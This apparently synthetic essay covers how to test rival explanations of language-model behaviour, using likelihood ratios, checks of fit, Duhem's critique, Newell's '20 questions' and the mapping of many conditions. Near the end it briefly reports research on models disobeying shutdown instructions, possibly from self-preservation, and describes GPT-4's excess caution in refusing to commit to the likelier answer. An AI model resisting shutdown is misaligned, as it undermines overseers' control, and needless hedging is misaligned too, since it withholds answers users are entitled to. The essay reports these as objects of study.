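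Neither way gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms for exclusive or, and each got a perfect score on the replacement test at several places in the network. Different algorithms can compute exclusive or through different intermediate steps. For example, one could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another could check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

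This is the same identifiability problem as with METR's success curves, but here it concerns the algorithm inside the network. Running the same tests on more inputs won't help, because the exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs and the explanations already pass on all four.

Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses. The first is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict or control the network. That is enough for some purposes, but it means giving up on finding out which algorithm the network uses. The second is to adopt stricter criteria, and the third is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

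The clock and pizza study suggests that combining tests can work. The symmetry of the gradients, the dependence on distance and the size of every score could each have contradicted the pizza hypothesis. Comparing scores is also a stricter test than checking whether answers are right, because each formula predicts all of the more than 200,000 scores. But these tests choose between two named algorithms, and don't rule out a third that would also pass. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores because different circuits can produce that pattern, and the circuits in their networks were more complicated than their simplest example. They can therefore say that a network belongs to the pizza family without knowing exactly how it does each step.

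Two explanations can also both be partly true. If two separate circuits each compute exclusive or, one may be a spare, in which case removing one would not change the network's answers. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as conflicting because they describe different causal paths from input to output. A researcher who only wants to know whether the network computes its answers or recalls them could accept both.

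### What carries over to large models

Most of these tests depend on knowing the training data. The stored-task predictor needs a list of training tasks, and nobody has such a list for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Raventós and colleagues say it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks or measure how varied those tasks are. The tests of recall described earlier therefore had to rely on changed numbers, new riddles and ciphers instead of a formula that predicts the answers of a model relying on recall.

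A tester can still compare a large model's predictions with a formula on an artificial task, such as ridge regression on pairs of numbers given in the prompt. A close match would be evidence against many simpler methods, such as copying the nearest example. But it would not rule out lookup, because the training data may have included thousands of similar regression problems, and with that many stored tasks, lookup and ridge regression can be hard to distinguish. Training an open model further on a small, known set of new tasks would partly restore the comparison between them, although the model could still use what it had learned before.

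The particular findings are less likely to carry over to large language models. The number of tasks at which a small network switches algorithms depends on the network's size and the number of dimensions, and small changes in design can turn a clock network into a pizza network. A small network that learns from its prompt instead of looking up tasks shows that transformers can do this, but not that a large language model does. The algorithm may also change during training. Several of these networks generalised at one point and relied on lookup later, so a developer who trains a model further would need to run the test again.

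## When neither hypothesis is right

Suppose the model in the word-problem example gets 24 of the 40 changed problems right. The likelihood ratio for computing over recall is then about 0.39, so the answers favour recall by only 2.6 to 1. A tester who looked only at this ratio would consider the two hypotheses nearly tied and ask for more problems.

But 24 is an unlikely score under either hypothesis. A model that computes should get about 32 right, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) of 2.5. A score of 24 is about 3.2 standard deviations below that, and such a model would score 24 or less about 3 times in 1,000. A model that recalls should get about 16 right, with a standard deviation of 3.1. A score of 24 is about 2.6 standard deviations above that, and such a model would score 24 or more about 8 times in 1,000. The ratio is near 1 because both hypotheses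 fit badly.

Adding more problems can make the ratio more misleading. If a model with a true accuracy of 65% gets 130 of 200 problems right, the ratio favours computing by more than 500,000 to 1, even though 130 is 5.3 standard deviations below the 160 that computing predicts. With enough problems, the ratio will strongly favour computing for any model with a true accuracy above about 61%, and recall for any model below that, even if neither prediction is close.

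### Checking each hypothesis on its own

The remedy is to check how well each hypothesis fits by itself, as well as comparing the two.

| Score out of 40 | Likelihood ratio | Standard deviations from "computes" | Standard deviations from "recalls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3 million to 1 for recall | −6.3 | 0 |
| 24 | 2.6 to 1 for recall | −3.2 | +2.6 |
| 26 | 14 to 1 for computing | −2.4 | +3.2 |
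| 32 | 650,000 to 1 for computing | 0 | +5.2 |
| 38 | 31 billion to 1 for computing | +2.4 | +7.1 |

A score of 38 has by far the largest ratio in favour of computing, but it fits that hypothesis no better than 26 does. The model may compute and make fewer slips than the tester assumed, or the problems may have been too easy.

A total score can also fit a hypothesis when the details don't. Suppose the model scores 32 and all eight of its wrong answers match the published ones. If the model computes, its errors should be spread evenly across the three wrong options, and all eight would match only once in 6,561 tests. So it helps to decide in advance which features of the results to check, such as the total, the choice of wrong answers and the difference between easy and hard problems. The list should be short, because some features will look odd by chance if a tester checks enough of them.

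For a composite hypothesis, the tester can fit the free parameters to the data, simulate a thousand tests under the fitted hypothesis, and count how many give results at least as unusual as the real test's.

Checks of fit have the weaknesses of any significance test. With 40 problems, a model that is really 70% accurate will often pass as one that computes with 80% accuracy. With tens of thousands of problems, even a nearly correct prediction will fail, so the tester again needs a margin, such as counting any accuracy within five points of 80% as "computes".

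### When an assumption is at fault

A bad fit doesn't show that the hypothesis is wrong. The standard deviations in the table assume that the 40 problems are independent. If the problems came from eight templates, and results on versions of the same template had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviations would be about 1.5 times as large. A score of 24 would then be 2.1 standard deviations from one prediction and 1.7 from the other, so it would not clearly refute either.

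The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this a general objection in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954), a translation of work from the early twentieth century. A physicist derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including some about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

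One of Duhem's examples is a test of Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied that light and dark bands would appear in a certain set-up. Wiener built the set-up, saw no bands and rejected the claim. But he had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim could still be true if brightness depended on potential energy instead.

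Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that refute one of two theories for good and establish the other. The best-known candidate was Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light is slower in water. Duhem replied that this refuted Newton's particle theory as a whole, and that physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result. Even refuting every particle theory would have established the wave theory only if no third kind of theory was possible. Physicists have since given up both Newton's particles and the mechanical medium in which the waves were supposed to travel.

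Blaming an assumption is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. Both proposals predicted a planet that astronomers could look for. An excuse for a language model's wrong answers should also make a prediction that can be checked. Somebody who says that the model computed correctly but the answer key was wrong can rework the 16 missed problems by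 hand.

Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, argues that Duhem's case against crucial experiments assumes that experimental science may use only deductive reasoning. Given some principle of inductive inference, a well-controlled experiment could provide good reason to prefer one hypothesis without proving it. Weber accepts, however, that similar problems arise for induction.

For example, before giving the model the word problems, the tester might put the chance of a faulty key that marks every answer to ten of them wrong at 1 in 100. A model that computes would score exactly 24 about 18% of the time with that key and about 0.2% of the time with a sound one. If the model does compute, a score of 24 therefore makes a faulty key about as likely as a sound one. Duhem is right that the score alone doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason to check the key before writing new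 problems.

### Whether two-way contests add up

O'Donohue and Buchanan make Duhem's point about a third theory in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, their criticism of Platt. Platt's method excludes hypotheses one after another, but nobody can list every possible hypothesis. They also object that Platt neglected the background knowledge scientists need to formulate a problem, and didn't make clear how to carry out each of his four steps.

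*Philosophy of science*, a set of online reading notes, reports the argument that "What causes depression?" is too vague to have a useful list of rival answers, so researchers must first find a better question. A test that looks decisive may also depend on a theory that later turns out to be wrong. People once argued that the earth couldn't be moving because a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. Galileo's account of motion explained why the stone would land there even if the earth were moving.

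According to the notes, the endless supply of alternatives isn't a problem, because science needs a good hypothesis and can improve on it later. That is fair if the surviving hypothesis is good. In the test with 130 right answers out of 200, the surviving hypothesis predicts an accuracy 15 points too high, and a tester who only eliminates rivals would never notice. The tester therefore also needs to check how well the surviving hypothesis fits the data.

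McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, denies that strong tests are better in general. In an experiment McDonald reviews, people who ran strong tests were much less likely to find or approach the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. Which strategy works better depends on how the explanations people think of relate to the truth, and nobody can know that beforehand. Rowland Davis took a milder view in 2006. He wrote that Platt's work was more an inspirational tract than a formal method, and that both critics and followers had taken it too seriously.

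In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell (1972) worried instead that even well-run contests between hypotheses may never add up to a theory. Newell worked in psychology and artificial intelligence, and wrote the paper after a symposium whose experiments he admired. He listed 24 oppositions that psychologists were trying to resolve, such as nature against nurture and serial against parallel processing. As far as he could see, they never settled any of them. The dispute over how people report sounds played to both ears at once had produced hundreds of papers in 18 years.

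Newell gave two main reasons. One is that researchers keep only a verdict from each experiment, such as "parallel", and drop the details that would show whether two experiments agree. The other is that people can do the same task by different methods, so someone can always explain an old result by proposing a new method. He told experimenters to find out which method each subject is using, and never to average over methods. For example, if each person learns something in a single step, but at different times, the average will show gradual learning even though nobody learned gradually.

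The 24 right answers could also come from a mix of methods. A model that computes the answers to half the problems and recalls the rest might get about 60% right on average, which is not the accuracy of either method. The tester would have to separate the two kinds of problem before the score meant much.

Newell's remedies were to build complete models of how people carry out a task, to study one complex task thoroughly, or to write a single program that does many tasks the way people do. All three require results to fit together. He also wanted anyone who challenges one result to show that the new explanation is consistent with most of the others. Tests of recall in language models fall short of this because the edited mathematics problems, new riddles and disguised languages described earlier come from different groups, which mostly tested different models. A hypothesis about recall would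 be far more convincing if it predicted one model's results on all three kinds of test.

### Mapping many conditions

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) takes up Newell's complaint and proposes a replacement for single contests. Its main example is whether a group does better than the same number of people working separately. After a century of experiments, some studies find that groups do better and others find that they do worse. The experiments differ in task, group size, incentives and much else, and nobody designed them to be compared. Larger samples, replication and preregistration make each finding more reliable but don't show how the findings fit together.

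Their alternative, integrative experiment design, has three phases:

1. List every feature in which experiments on the question might differ, so that each possible experiment has a place on a map. For group performance, they expect more than 50 such features.
2. Run experiments sampled from across the map, including places that no current theory picks out.
3. Build a theory from the results, and judge it by how well it predicts conditions that nobody has run yet.

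For the word problems, the features might include the length of the numbers, the wording, the language and whether the model can write out its reasoning. Suppose half of the 40 problems have short numbers and half have long ones, and the model gets 18 of the short-number problems right and 6 of the long-number ones. The total is still 24 out of 40, but the split suggests that the model calculates well with short numbers and badly with long ones. Neither original hypothesis involved length. A test using only one length could have favored either hypothesis, and two testers who chose different lengths might have published opposite conclusions.

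Each two-setting feature added to the map doubles the number of possible experiments, so eight features give 256, 20 give more than a million, and 30 give more than a billion. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest sampling the larger maps, either at random or with a program that picks the most informative next experiment. Testing 40 problems in each of 256 conditions requires 10,240 answers, which a model can often produce cheaply but most laboratories could not collect from people.

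Listing the features also takes judgement. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that a map may lack an important feature, in which case two experiments at the same point can give different results. In one of the published commentaries, Sebastian Musslick and his co-authors warn that mapping known kinds of experiment too early could discourage people from inventing better ones. In the study of disguised languages, for instance, the decisive step was to replace the English translations with translations into Japanese and other languages. A map made before anyone suspected copying might well have left out that change.

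Mapping also uses many test items on which the hypotheses agree, which testers try to avoid when they look for discriminating items, but it can reveal a pattern that none of the hypotheses predicted. It seems most useful before testers compare hypotheses, when they don't yet know which ones are worth comparing, and again afterwards, to find out how far the predictions of the better-supported hypothesis hold.

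### Three explanations for one failure

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations at once in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but the design is still instructive.

One study compared language models with people on several tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. One test used stories about a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer in every story is no. GPT-4 did much worse than people on this test, though it matched or beat them on the others. LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was the weakest of the three main models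 on the other tests. On this one it beat people and got everything right in all but one of its 15 sessions.

If the only hypotheses were that a model understands a faux pas or that it doesn't, LLaMA2 would have passed and GPT-4 would have failed. But the GPT models claimed that the speaker knew in only 2 of 349 responses. Nearly all their wrong answers were that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for this, and changed the question to whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

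| Explanation | What goes wrong | Prediction for the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of inference | The model can't work out what the speaker knew | It won't produce the right answer as a plausible explanation |
| Buridan's ass | It thinks of several possibilities but can't rank them | It will present them as equally plausible |
| Excess caution | It knows which is likeliest but won't commit to it | It will say that the speaker more likely didn't know |

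(Buridan's ass is the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally good bales of hay.)

GPT-4 answered every item correctly, as excess caution predicts. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

A fourth possibility was that the model assumed the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said. This would also produce a perfect score, because that was always the right answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, one suggesting that the speaker didn't know, one suggesting that the speaker did, and one neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both of the first two versions. It was unsure about 42 of 90 neutral stories (47%), compared with 9% for people, which again fits excess caution.

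LLaMA2's answers didn't differ significantly between the neutral stories and those suggesting that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues conclude that its success on the original test was illusory and may reflect a bias towards assuming that the speaker didn't know. The bias can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA2 answered "didn't know" more often for a real faux pas than for a neutral story. The evidence that its answers were the same for neutral stories and those suggesting knowledge is also weak, with a Bayes factor of only about 1.8 to 1.

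The experiment supports excess caution as the explanation but doesn't show where the caution came from. Strachan and colleagues suggest that it came from training meant to stop the models from making things up, though they had no version of GPT-4 without that training to compare. It is also debatable whether GPT-4 failed the original test. People's answers set the standard for a correct answer, but the story about the curtains never says what Lisa knew, so "it is unclear" is a defensible reply to a literal question.

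Strachan and colleagues also tested the assumption that people who understand beliefs can cope with altered false-belief stories. In the standard story, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the reader has to say where the owner will look. Earlier researchers had changed details, for example by making the containers transparent, and GPT models then did badly. This looked like evidence that the models relied on a familiar script, but when Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, they also failed on half of the alterations. Some failures, by people or models, may have come from overlooking the transparency rather than from difficulty with beliefs.

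### More rivals, mixtures and "none of these"

Adding rival hypotheses helped with GPT-4, and it helped Gibson and colleagues when they moved from two predictors to four. But it helps only if somebody thinks of the right one. In the debate over METR's success curves, researchers argued about whether the hazard was constant or falling, even though differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same curve. Each new rival also needs items that separate it from the others, so going from three hypotheses to ten increases the number of pairs to separate from three to 45.

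A longer list of hypotheses may also include a rival that nobody holds. Some researchers tested whether self-preservation or unclear instructions better explained why models disobeyed shutdown instructions. The original experimenters replied that they had instead proposed a drive to finish the task. Adversarial collaboration can help prevent such mistakes.

When a result falls between two predictions, the most natural next hypothesis is often a mixture of the two. Every score from 16 to 32 fits some mixture, so the wrong answers are a better test than the total. Under the earlier assumptions about which options each kind of model would choose, an equal mixture should give the published answer in about 10 of the 16 wrong answers. A model that computes but makes more slips than expected should give it in about 5.

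Testers can also include an explicit "none of these" option. To compare it with the others, they have to give it some prediction, and a simple choice is that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the three options start out equally probable, the probabilities after the test are:

| Score out of 40 | Computes | Recalls | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | less than 0.1% | 84% | 16% |
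| 24 | 6% | 16% | 78% |
| 32 | 86% | less than 0.1% | 14% |

The vague option does worse than a sharp hypothesis that predicts well, but better than both sharp hypotheses when they predict badly. Its final probability depends on the starting probabilities. If "none of these" starts at 10% and the other two at 45% each, a score of 24 raises it to only 44%. A tester who doesn't want to argue about starting probabilities can instead report the separate checks of fit, which reveal much the same problem.

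Concluding that neither hypothesis is right gives testers no useful prediction about the next test, so they have to look for a fault in the test and then for a pattern in the answers, such as a difference between short and long numbers. Because an explanation found this way is based on the 40 answers, they still have to try it on new problems.
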